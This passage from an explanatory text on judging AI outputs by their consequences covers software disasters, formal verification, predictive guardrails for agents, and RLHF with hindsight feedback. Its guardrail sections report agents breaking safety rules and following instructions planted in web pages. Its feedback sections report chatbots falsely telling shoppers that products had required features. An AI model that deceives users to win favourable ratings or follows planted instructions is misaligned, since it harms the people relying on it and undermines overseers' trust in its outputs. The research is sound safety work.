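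A fault of this kind killed patients in the 1980s. It was in the software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. If an operator chose the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software could miss the correction and the machine could deliver a massive overdose. Beginners typed too slowly to trigger the fault. In an investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner counted six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them caused by this fault. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same fault in its software, but separate safety circuits kept the beam from firing, so the fault was only a nuisance.

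Other programs can matter just as much. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an abandoned function, and the eighth server still had that function. When the market opened, the server sent a flood of unwanted orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those as well. A reviewer could have read every line of the new software without learning about the eighth server or guessing how the staff would react.

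### Proving that a program meets its specification

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. *Formal verification* aims to cover all of them. A programmer writes a *specification*, which is a precise statement of what the program should do, and then proves by logic that the program meets it on every permitted input. A common notation, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, is

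{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

This means that if *P* is true before the command *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. A specification for the cash machine might be:

{balance ≥ amount} balance := balance − amount {balance ≥ 0}

To prove it, the programmer puts the new balance into the condition on the right. That gives balance − amount ≥ 0, which is the same as balance ≥ amount, the condition on the left. The proof covers every balance and every amount, but it assumes that nothing else changes the balance between the check and the subtraction, which is false with two cash machines.

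Proofs about larger programs have the same form. They establish that

program + *M* + *E* ⇒ *S*

where *M* is a model of the machine, *E* is a set of assumptions about its surroundings and *S* is the specification. To conclude that running the program will turn out well, an evaluator also has to believe that the real machine fits *M*, that the real surroundings fit *E*, and that *S* captures what people want.

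Verification would probably have caught the Steam fault, because anyone trying to prove that the script deletes only files inside the Steam folder would have got stuck at the case where `cd` fails. GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) points out that uninstalling Steam on Windows also removes the whole folder it is in, along with anything else the user keeps there. But verification against the same specification would have missed this problem, because the uninstaller deletes only the contents of its own folder.

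Engineers have verified some substantial programs. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code, and it assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, worked correctly. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. The bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the verified parts, such as the specification, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the systems to the network.

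### Does proof stop at the model?

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. It had picked up the rising moon. The officers in charge doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which nobody had told the computer.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used this case to argue that programmers always write with a simplified model of the world in mind. In the radar's model, for instance, a certain pattern of echoes meant missiles. The specification uses the same model, so a proof of correctness shows only that the program matches the specification. Logic cannot establish that the model fits the world, and the program acts on the world, including everything the model leaves out. Smith thought "correct" was a misleading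 word for what such proofs show.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a stronger claim three years later in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof applies to an abstract machine, which follows its rules by definition. A physical computer can overheat or wear out, and we can learn only by observation whether it follows the rules. A proof's conclusion about a real computer's behaviour is therefore no more certain than the evidence about the hardware. Fetzer concluded that verification was "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable guarantee of how programs will perform.

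Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that had published the article, calling it ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous and complaining that Fetzer had misrepresented the purpose of verification. Others were calmer. John Dobson and Brian Randell suggested that specialists understood the limits of verification well enough, but that its public image exaggerated what it could do. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that the gap between a proof and a computer is the familiar gap between applied mathematics and the thing it describes. Engineers face the same gap when they calculate the load on a bridge.

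Fetzer was right that proof cannot make a physical result certain, but an evaluator rarely needs certainty. A proof that removes most of a program's errors is still useful because it makes a good result more likely. Smith's argument is more troubling in practice. The Steam script, the Therac-25 and Knight's eighth server all ran their code as written, on working chips, in circumstances that the programmers had not considered.

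### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want the proof to cover the surroundings too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a family of such proposals and defines a guaranteed safe system as one with three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its environment, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces either a proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model or an upper limit on the probability that the system will violate the specification. In the terms used here, the world model supplies P(*w*′ | *w*, do(*y*)), the chance of each later state of the world if someone uses the output.

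The world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and it can err on the side of caution by allowing for more possibilities than will occur. A car that brakes at speed *v* on a road with friction *μ* stops after a distance of about *v*²/(2*μg*), where *g* is the strength of gravity. Nobody knows the friction on the next stretch of road, but the model can allow for anything from 0.3 to 0.9. At 15 metres per second, the stopping distance is then at most about 38 metres. If the car always keeps a gap of 40 metres, it stops in time on every road in the model.

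On ice, friction can fall to 0.1, and the car needs 115 metres. The proof is still valid, but the model didn't include ice. An evaluator can allow for this with a simple inequality:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model holds) + P(the model fails)

If the verifier puts the first term at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model has left out something important, the evaluator can be sure only that the risk is no more than about 1%. To lower that figure much, the evaluator would have to learn more about roads, because a stronger proof would hardly change it.

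Critics of guaranteed safe AI focus on the second term. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most ambitious uses, such as ruling out harm from a new biological sequence, would need models of living things, and data about them, that nobody is close to having. Sanjit Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, had already listed modelling the environment among the main challenges for verified AI. Supporters can answer that many useful systems work in narrower settings. A controller for part of a power grid, for example, acts on equipment that engineers already describe with equations. That seems a fair answer for the grid, but it doesn't extend to a general assistant that advises millions of people.

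Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple led at its launch, to develop the necessary tools and try them in areas such as energy. Other researchers have worked on proofs about the models themselves. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 very small networks, built like language models, that picked the largest number from a list. Those proofs are about what a network will output, so they don't require a world model.

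Writing proofs has also become much easier. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that in 2022, an AI system that could fill in and verify the details of a research paper's proofs seemed a distant dream. AI systems now find the proofs themselves. This helps with the verifier, but the proofs still assume that the world model is correct.

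### When the proof is the output

Validity, the property that matters most in mathematics, belongs to the output itself. One example is an AI result from October 2026 about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no method can do fundamentally better: for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm needs about 2^(*cn*) steps.

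OpenAI's model proved the hypothesis false by finding a faster algorithm. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) sets out, the exponent in its running time is at most a constant multiple of

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive constant *c*. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰, 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ and 0.02 when *n* is 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

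OpenAI released the result with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The check requires only the statement and the proof, with no information about patients, servers or spam filters. It also works when people don't understand the argument. A Claude model at Anthropic found another refutation, which the company published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A label on the paper records that humans understand "some parts", and Lean checks the rest in the same way.

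Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem people care about. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), warns that Lean proofs are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement of the OpenAI result and found it correct, with a slightly weaker limit on the running time that still refutes the hypothesis. Fetzer's worry also applies, because Lean runs on physical computers, but anyone who suspects a hardware fault can repeat the check on another machine.

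A valid proof can have little practical effect. Szeider calculated that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying every possibility until the variables and clauses number at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version will ever beat the methods engineers already use for such problems. However, researchers had assumed the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard, and the theorem has left those results without support.

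### Valid findings with uncertain effects

A mathematical result in cryptography may help someone break into a real system, so the question of consequences arises again. Some of these results are easy to confirm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Green notes that anyone can check such an attack by running its code against a weakened version of the scheme for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. The attack was real, but it didn't affect any system in use.

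Anthropic's results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newest encryption standards, were harder to interpret. A group of cryptographers assessed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new attack, which would need a large quantum computer, becomes much faster than earlier ones as a quantity called the degree grows. But the standards fix the degree at 256 and increase security in another way. Against the smallest version of the standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, much worse than known attacks. The group expected others to improve the method, but left open whether that would ever make the standards easier to break.

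A more serious announcement followed within days, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. The companies have not published their methods. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery "new" and "valid", said it concerned algorithms in current use, and saw no immediate threat.

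The official advice seemed inconsistent. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies had announced on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented this as a disagreement within the government.

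Both pieces of advice could be right, because the effect of a weakness depends on what people are protecting. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Under a test by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, a message that must stay secret for *x* years is at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *y* is the number of years it takes to switch to safer encryption and *z* is the number of years until a practical attack arrives. Suppose the switch takes 3 years and an attack is 10 years away. A password that will change next year is safe, since 1 + 3 is less than 10, but a spy's name that must stay secret for 25 years is at risk, since 25 + 3 is more than 10.

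None of these numbers can be calculated from the mathematics of the weakness alone. How long the switch takes depends on budgets and old equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward to the first half of 2027, while Britain has kept its target of the end of 2030 for its most important systems. About 70% of British internet traffic already has the newer protection, according to Whitehouse. How soon an attack comes depends on who else finds the weaknesses. The companies' secrecy may delay this, but the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

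## Machines that predict the effects of an action

Guaranteed safe AI needs a world model that a verifier can reason about, usually in the form of equations. Some developers instead train a machine to predict what an action will do, and consult it before the action is taken. Nobody writes down the machine's assumptions, because it learns from examples, but it can forecast the effects of almost anything an agent might do, including actions that no engineer thought of.

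### Predict, check and revise

A *guardrail* is a program that checks an agent's actions before they run. Most guardrails look for actions that seem harmful in the present situation, such as a click on a suspicious link. A *predictive guardrail* also considers what the action is likely to lead to. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a project that needs a different version of the programming language Python. The agent may propose changing the version that the whole computer uses. The project would then run, but other programs that depend on the old version would break, and the owner might have to reinstall the system.

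When the agent proposes an action, here the change of version, the guardrail SafePred gives the proposal to a second language model, along with a description of the screen, the task, the latest steps, the current plan and a list of safety rules. This model predicts what the action will change immediately and how it will affect the rest of the task. It also lists the rules that these effects would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else, perhaps a separate copy of Python just for this project. Each new proposal is checked the same way, up to a maximum number of attempts.

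The predictor is meant to answer the consequence question, P(*w*′ | *w*, do(*y*)), but it has only a description, *d*, of the present state, so at best it can estimate P(*w*′ | *d*, do(*y*)). The forecast may be wrong because the description omits something important, or because the predictor has learned the wrong thing about how the world changes.

A developer can instead try the action in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment. In the Python example, an engineer would copy the whole system, change the version there and see which programs still start. The engineer observes the result and doesn't have to rely on a forecast. But a sandbox shows only what is in the copy. On the server with the customers' pictures, a trial run would show the agent deleting `photos_tmp`, but not that the pictures were stored nowhere else. A company also can't copy its 4,000 customers to test an email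 on them. A predictor can take the customers into account, though it may be wrong about them.

### Language models that stand in for a computer

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) describes training the Code World Model to predict what programs do as well as what they look like. The team recorded the values of a program's variables after each line ran. If a program starts with a total of 0 and adds 2 and then 5, the record shows the total as 0, 2 and 7. The team collected such records for more than 120 million Python functions and trained the model to continue them. The model scored 94.3% on the part of the CruxEval test that involves predicting what a short function will return for a given input.

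That is a high score on a question about computation. The function records left out external side effects, such as a deleted file, and the Steam script was dangerous only because of such effects. But the team also trained the model on 3 million runs in which an agent edited code and typed commands in isolated environments, so the training data included output from real systems.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained models to predict such replies. Given a session's history and the next command, the model predicts what the computer would send back. The models cover seven settings, including command-line terminals, web searches and Android phones. To test them, the team took 2,170 steps from real sessions and had another language model compare each prediction with the real reply. The larger Qwen model scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. The Qwen model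 scored 57.73 on terminal commands but only 37.82 on web searches, where the content keeps changing.

These scores measure resemblance, so 58.71 does not mean that 58.71% of the predictions were right. The contents of a file had to match exactly, but a made-up process number counted as correct if it was plausible. The simulation also got worse without a detailed description of the starting state. For example, a model cannot predict that an installation will fail for lack of disk space unless its input includes how full the disk is.

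*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) is a stricter test. It gave 20 models 1,632 tasks and counted a prediction as correct only if the whole result was right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.57%, and the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model got 14.46%. For 631 of the tasks, no model predicted the result correctly. Some Claude models scored low partly because they refused many of the tasks, mostly under safeguards against cyberattacks.

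The models did worst when an action affected things not named in it. Their average success rate was 43.49% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only what was named, and 5.10% when it also changed something else. Most tasks in the hardest group were long, artificial audits in which one wrong value meant failure, so side effects alone do not explain the drop. In one audit, the result depended on a number that had changed 49 times over 720 turns without appearing on the screen. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 got 262, so its final answer was wrong even though the rest of its arithmetic was correct.

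### Agents with a perfect simulator

Even a perfect predictor helps only if the agent uses it well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* with nine models on four kinds of task, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes into place. The agents could try any move in an exact copy of the environment before making it, so the forecasts were always right.

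Most of the agents did slightly worse when they could consult a simulator. GPT-4o's average success rate fell from 40% to 36%, and that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5's rose only from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick consulted the simulator on nearly every task, and GPT-5 on about a fifth of them. GPT-5 never used the video generator that was available to supply forecasts for a separate set of questions about pictures. Performance fell further when the researchers required the agents to simulate every move before making it.

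The agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without getting closer to the goal. Others simulated only the answer they already favoured and took the result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several options and comparing them. All nine models are now old, and training might well correct these habits. But the experiment separates forecasting well from deciding well, since the agents' decisions got worse even though the simulator's forecasts were perfect.

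### Good results for SafePred and DreamGuard

A guardrail can avoid some of these problems by making the check compulsory and stopping actions itself. Chen and colleagues tested one such guardrail, SafePred, on a GPT-4o agent. On WASP, a set of web tasks with malicious instructions planted in the pages, the agent followed the safety rules in 54.8% of tasks without a guardrail and 97.6% with SafePred. On OS-Harm, which covers ordinary desktop programs, compliance rose from 87.0% to 99.0%. The agent's task success rate also rose, from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP and from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm.

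SafePred's largest gain was against planted instructions, which the researchers classed as a short-term risk. On the tasks with long-term risks, the agent already complied 93.2% of the time, so there was little room to improve. SafePred and a plain written reminder about safety each raised compliance to 100%, but the agent completed 35% of those tasks with SafePred and only 2.3% with the reminder.

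*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster guardrail, which takes about 25 milliseconds per check. It summarizes the run so far as a fixed-length list of numbers and predicts how the next action will change that summary, rather than writing a forecast in words. From the prediction it calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up. This is meant to catch cases where each step looks routine, such as an agent finding an internal file, moving it to a shared workspace and later creating a public link.

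On SafetyDrift, a test of risks that build gradually, DreamGuard stepped in before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. Its developers had trained it on other runs from the same collection, and judging from the percentages, the test appears to have had only about 30 unsafe runs. On the other three tests, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs, with false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones. When it guarded a working agent, its safety rate was 72.92%.

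Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on their four tests, where it flagged only 14.7% to 37.5% of unsafe runs. These figures are not directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' 97.6%, which is the share of tasks in which an agent stayed within the rules after receiving SafePred's advice. The lower figures also come from the developers of a rival system. Even so, a buyer could not infer from SafePred's original results how it would do on a new set of tasks.

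### Three degrees of reliance on prediction

An independent comparison gave more mixed results. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models as agents and seven as predictors. They took tasks from HarnessAudit, which covers digital office work with rules about access and privacy, and IS-Bench, which covers simulated household chores.

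The agents worked under three arrangements. With no prediction, they chose their own actions. With optional prediction, they could request a forecast and were free to ignore it. With compulsory prediction, a gate checked each eligible action and sent risky ones back for revision, similar to how SafePred works. The table below gives the results for two of the agents, with office results as scores out of 100 and household results as percentages of tasks.

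| Agent and arrangement | Office: safety | Office: completion | Household: completed | Household: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, none | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, optional | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, compulsory | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, optional | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0 | 22.0 |
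| GPT-5.6 Terra, compulsory | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 26.0 |

The compulsory gate made office work safer for all four agents, by 3 to 10 points, but lowered task completion for three. In household tasks, it raised the share completed safely for only one agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash, from 20.4% to 33.0%. Optional forecasts made little consistent difference.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6 Terra's safe completions in the household fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when forecasts were optional, but it never requested one there, so forecasts cannot have caused the fall.

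The gate also increased token use. An office task took about 135,000 tokens without predictions and 850,000 with the gate, 6.3 times as many. Household tasks took 3.2 times as many tokens with the gate as without it. Each check required the predictor to process the situation again, and each rejected action meant another round of planning.

These gains are much smaller than those Chen and colleagues reported, though both studies used a similar kind of prediction. SafePred's agent ran on an older model that broke the rules in nearly half of the WASP tasks, so there was far more for a guardrail to correct. A predictive gate probably helps in office work, but how much depends heavily on the agent and the task.

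### How an accurate predictor can miss most of the danger

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictors on recorded runs with known outcomes. The predictors judged the proposed action and each of the next five in the office tasks, and the proposed action and the next two in the household tasks. Several predictors' accuracy stayed fairly steady as they looked further ahead, but their *recall*, the share of risky actions they identified, dropped sharply after the first action. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall, however, held up comparatively well when the model judged the later actions directly.

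Accuracy can stay high because most actions are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky. A predictor that never gives a warning is right about the other 950, so its accuracy is 95%. Two more useful predictors might perform like this:

| Predictor | Risky actions caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 50 | 5 | 95.5% | 20% |
| B | 45 of 50 | 100 | 89.5% | 90% |

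Predictor A is more accurate but misses 40 risky actions, while predictor B misses 5. B raises 95 more false alarms and misses 35 fewer risks, so it is the better choice whenever a missed risk does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the risky action might delete a company's records and a false alarm causes a minute's delay, B is clearly the better choice despite being less accurate.

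### Checking each action in a sandbox

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecasts with sandbox trials. They first ran each checked action in a separate copy of the office environment and tested the result against the safety rules. Violations still occurred later in the runs. Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as its 85.1 with ordinary forecasts, and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 78.3. But Gemini 3.7 Flash's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4.

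A trial shows what one action does in one state, as far as the available checks can detect. An action can pass and still make a later violation possible. For example, moving a confidential file into a workspace that only authorized people can open breaks no rule. If the system later creates a public link to that workspace, the check on that action may not cover the workspace's contents. To catch this, the guardrail has to track the whole run, as DreamGuard is meant to do, or test entire plans, which requires a sandbox that reproduces everything the plan interacts with.

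The agents also did not always use forecasts well. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail stopped it and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail allowed the action with the strip still on.

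Repeated attempts give a faulty gate more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it approves 20% of dangerous actions, and an agent proposes five dangerous versions of the same action. If the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one version is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Limiting attempts reduces this risk but also ends some tasks the agent could have completed safely.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced each forecast's explanation with irrelevant text, but the gate still used the original judgement of whether the action was risky. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they also reversed the risk judgements, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little has few opportunities to break a rule, so a high safety score alone is weak evidence that the system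 predicted any danger.

### Predicting experiments before anyone runs them

Researchers have also asked models to predict the results of experiments that take people days or months, including some that run on a computer. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that reads a machine learning program, a summary of its data and a time limit, and predicts what the program will print when it finishes. Its predictions agreed with the real output 62.8% of the time when it also had to predict some structured details of the run, and 59.4% of the time when it didn't.

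In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two research ideas had worked better in published tests. Guessing would be right half the time. Their specially trained system, which could search for related papers, chose correctly in 77% of cases. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts. General-purpose models of the time did no better than chance. On unpublished ideas, the system scored 63.6%.

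*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Models and experts saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. The models picked the real version 81.4% of the time on average and the experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing between two options, one of which is always right, is easier than forecasting a result from scratch, as a laboratory planning a new experiment would have to do.

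Language models have also predicted people's survey answers well. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. A correlation measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects, not whether the predicted sizes are right. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, but a government relying on the doubled figures would expect twice the benefit.

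People's behaviour can be harder to predict than their survey answers. In a 2021 study led by the economist Katherine Milkman, researchers tested 54 programmes meant to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. The researchers could try them all because the programmes were cheap and produced results within weeks. Few governments can test pension reforms this way, so there is little evidence of how well anyone can predict the effects of such policies.

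### Evidence about the predictor

An evaluator who relies on a world model needs some reason to believe its predictions, because a simulation can be coherent and still be wrong. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent played ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, while a language model made up the game's replies. The agent completed 97% of its tasks in this simulation, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, only 3% succeeded. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game did not support. The simulator replied that the object was now in place, and everything that followed was consistent with that mistake.

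The researchers then gave the simulator a reference book compiled from 40 recorded games and had it track each change. The agent's success in the simulation fell to 88%, but 85% of its tasks now succeeded on replay. In a second game, about science experiments, the agent's success was 87.5% in the simulation and 60% on replay. Records of how an environment really behaves therefore helped a great deal, and the replay measured the remaining error.

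When a harm is rare, there is little evidence of how well a machine can predict it. To be 95% confident that a predictor misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions, an evaluator would need to test it on about 300 of them, chosen at random from those it will face, with no misses. An evaluator can easily collect 300 examples of deleted files in a sandbox, but there may not have been 300 comparable failed bank rescues in history.

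The operators of a guardrail can see what follows from the actions it allows, but not what would have followed from the ones it blocks, so they cannot tell how many of its warnings were false alarms. They can test a sample of the blocked actions in a sandbox if the possible harm would show up there. But to test a blocked message to customers or course of treatment, they would have to expose people to the risk that the guardrail was supposed to prevent.

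## Feedback from people who see the output but not its results

A guardrail that mispredicts an output's effects makes one mistake at a time, but a person who does so while rating outputs for training can do more lasting damage, because training makes the model more likely to produce whatever that person liked. In RLHF, raters usually judge an output before anyone has used it. This is *foresight feedback*, because it depends on the rater's prediction of the results. In *hindsight feedback*, the rater sees real or simulated results first.

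### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the difference in two formulas. They consider a person who talks to a model and then acts. The benefit to that person is the utility

U = Σ γᵗ × r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

This adds up the rewards *r* from each later state of the world *s*ₜ and each action *a*ₜ. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives distant rewards less weight. Let EU(*s*, *z*) be the average utility if the conversation ends with the world in state *s* and the person in state of mind *z*, which affects what the person does next. Then

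Foresight value = Σ *b*(*s* | *z*) × EU(*s*, *z*)

Hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s* | *z*_W) × EU(*s*, *z*)

In the first formula, *b* stands for what the person believes about the world after the conversation. In the second, *P* is a world model's estimate, and *z*_W is that model's internal state. A chatbot's words can change *b*, and so raise the foresight value without making the person better off, but they can't change *P* unless someone feeds the conversation to the world model.

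One of the study's conversations shows the effect. A customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution and has to ask a chatbot about the features. Television A costs $1,860 and has 8K, B costs $1,010 and has no listed resolution, and C costs $1,438 and has 8K. Liang and colleagues set the utility at 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is

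U = lowest price of any option that meets the requirement / price paid

Buying C therefore gives 1,438/1,438 = 1, and buying A gives 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. A chatbot trained on ordinary feedback stated that B had 8K, and the customer chose B. Suppose the customer is 95% sure that this is true. If B did have 8K, it would be the cheapest suitable set and the utility would be 1, so the foresight value is

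0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

If television B turns out not to have 8K, the utility is −1. A customer who rates the chatbot before the television arrives doesn't know that yet and bases the rating on the 0.90.

False claims have the greatest advantage over honest answers when the truth is disappointing. If no set in the shop has 8K, an honest answer leads to no purchase and a utility of 0. A false claim that the customer believes has a foresight value of 0.90, so the customer rates it higher, and training makes such claims more common. In another of the study's conversations, the chatbot trained on ordinary feedback claimed that two sets had 8K when none did.

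### Shops, restaurants and online courses

Liang and colleagues tested this in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each conversation offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbots were two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the results and gave the feedback. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 pairs of conversations for training and 1,000 for validation, all marked with the customer's preference. They tested the chatbots on another 1,200 examples.

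The simulated customer chose between two conversations either as soon as they ended (ordinary feedback) or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement (hindsight). The table gives the shop results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with DPO, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the preferences. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
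|---|---|---|
| DPO, ordinary | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, ordinary | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, both rose. The same was true of the restaurant and course chatbots. The simulator did not need to be especially good, since PPO training still produced a utility of 0.12 when the researchers simulated results with the chatbot's own small model.

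The effects spread beyond shopping. TrustLLM is a set of tests that includes questions designed to bring out made-up facts. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 accuracy on those questions before training. After training on shop conversations alone, it averaged 0.43 with ordinary feedback and 0.50 with hindsight.

A language model had supplied all the "human" feedback in training, so the researchers also recruited 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots. Buyers at first rated the two versions of Llama-3-8B almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on ordinary feedback and 3.69 to the one trained on hindsight feedback. After the buyers learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the ordinary chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's stayed about the same, at 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.43 with the hindsight chatbot. The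 researchers measured regret by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the item, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively.

These people chose their questions from a short menu, and each person had a single requirement that was either met or not. Few real decisions have such clear results. But the chatbots had a complete list of features and could have told the truth every time, so they didn't make the false claims out of ignorance.

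Hindsight can also miss a chatbot's mistake. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Model A had them at $950 and model B at $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A had them. The customer bought A and got adjustable racks, but paid $180 more than necessary, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. The simulated hindsight didn't reveal the overpayment because it covered only the item the customer had bought. The researchers also tried full hindsight, with information about every option, which real customers rarely get.

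### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The dishwasher customer misjudged the purchase because of a fact about the present, the price of B. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general theory of evaluators who have only part of the evidence. Let G(*h*) be the true value of a complete history *h*, meaning everything that happened during a task, and let *o* be what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator has to guess the history, and gives each possibility *h*′ a probability B(*h*′ | *o*). The value they assign is therefore

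G_obs(*h*) = Σ B(*h*′ | *o*) × G(*h*′)

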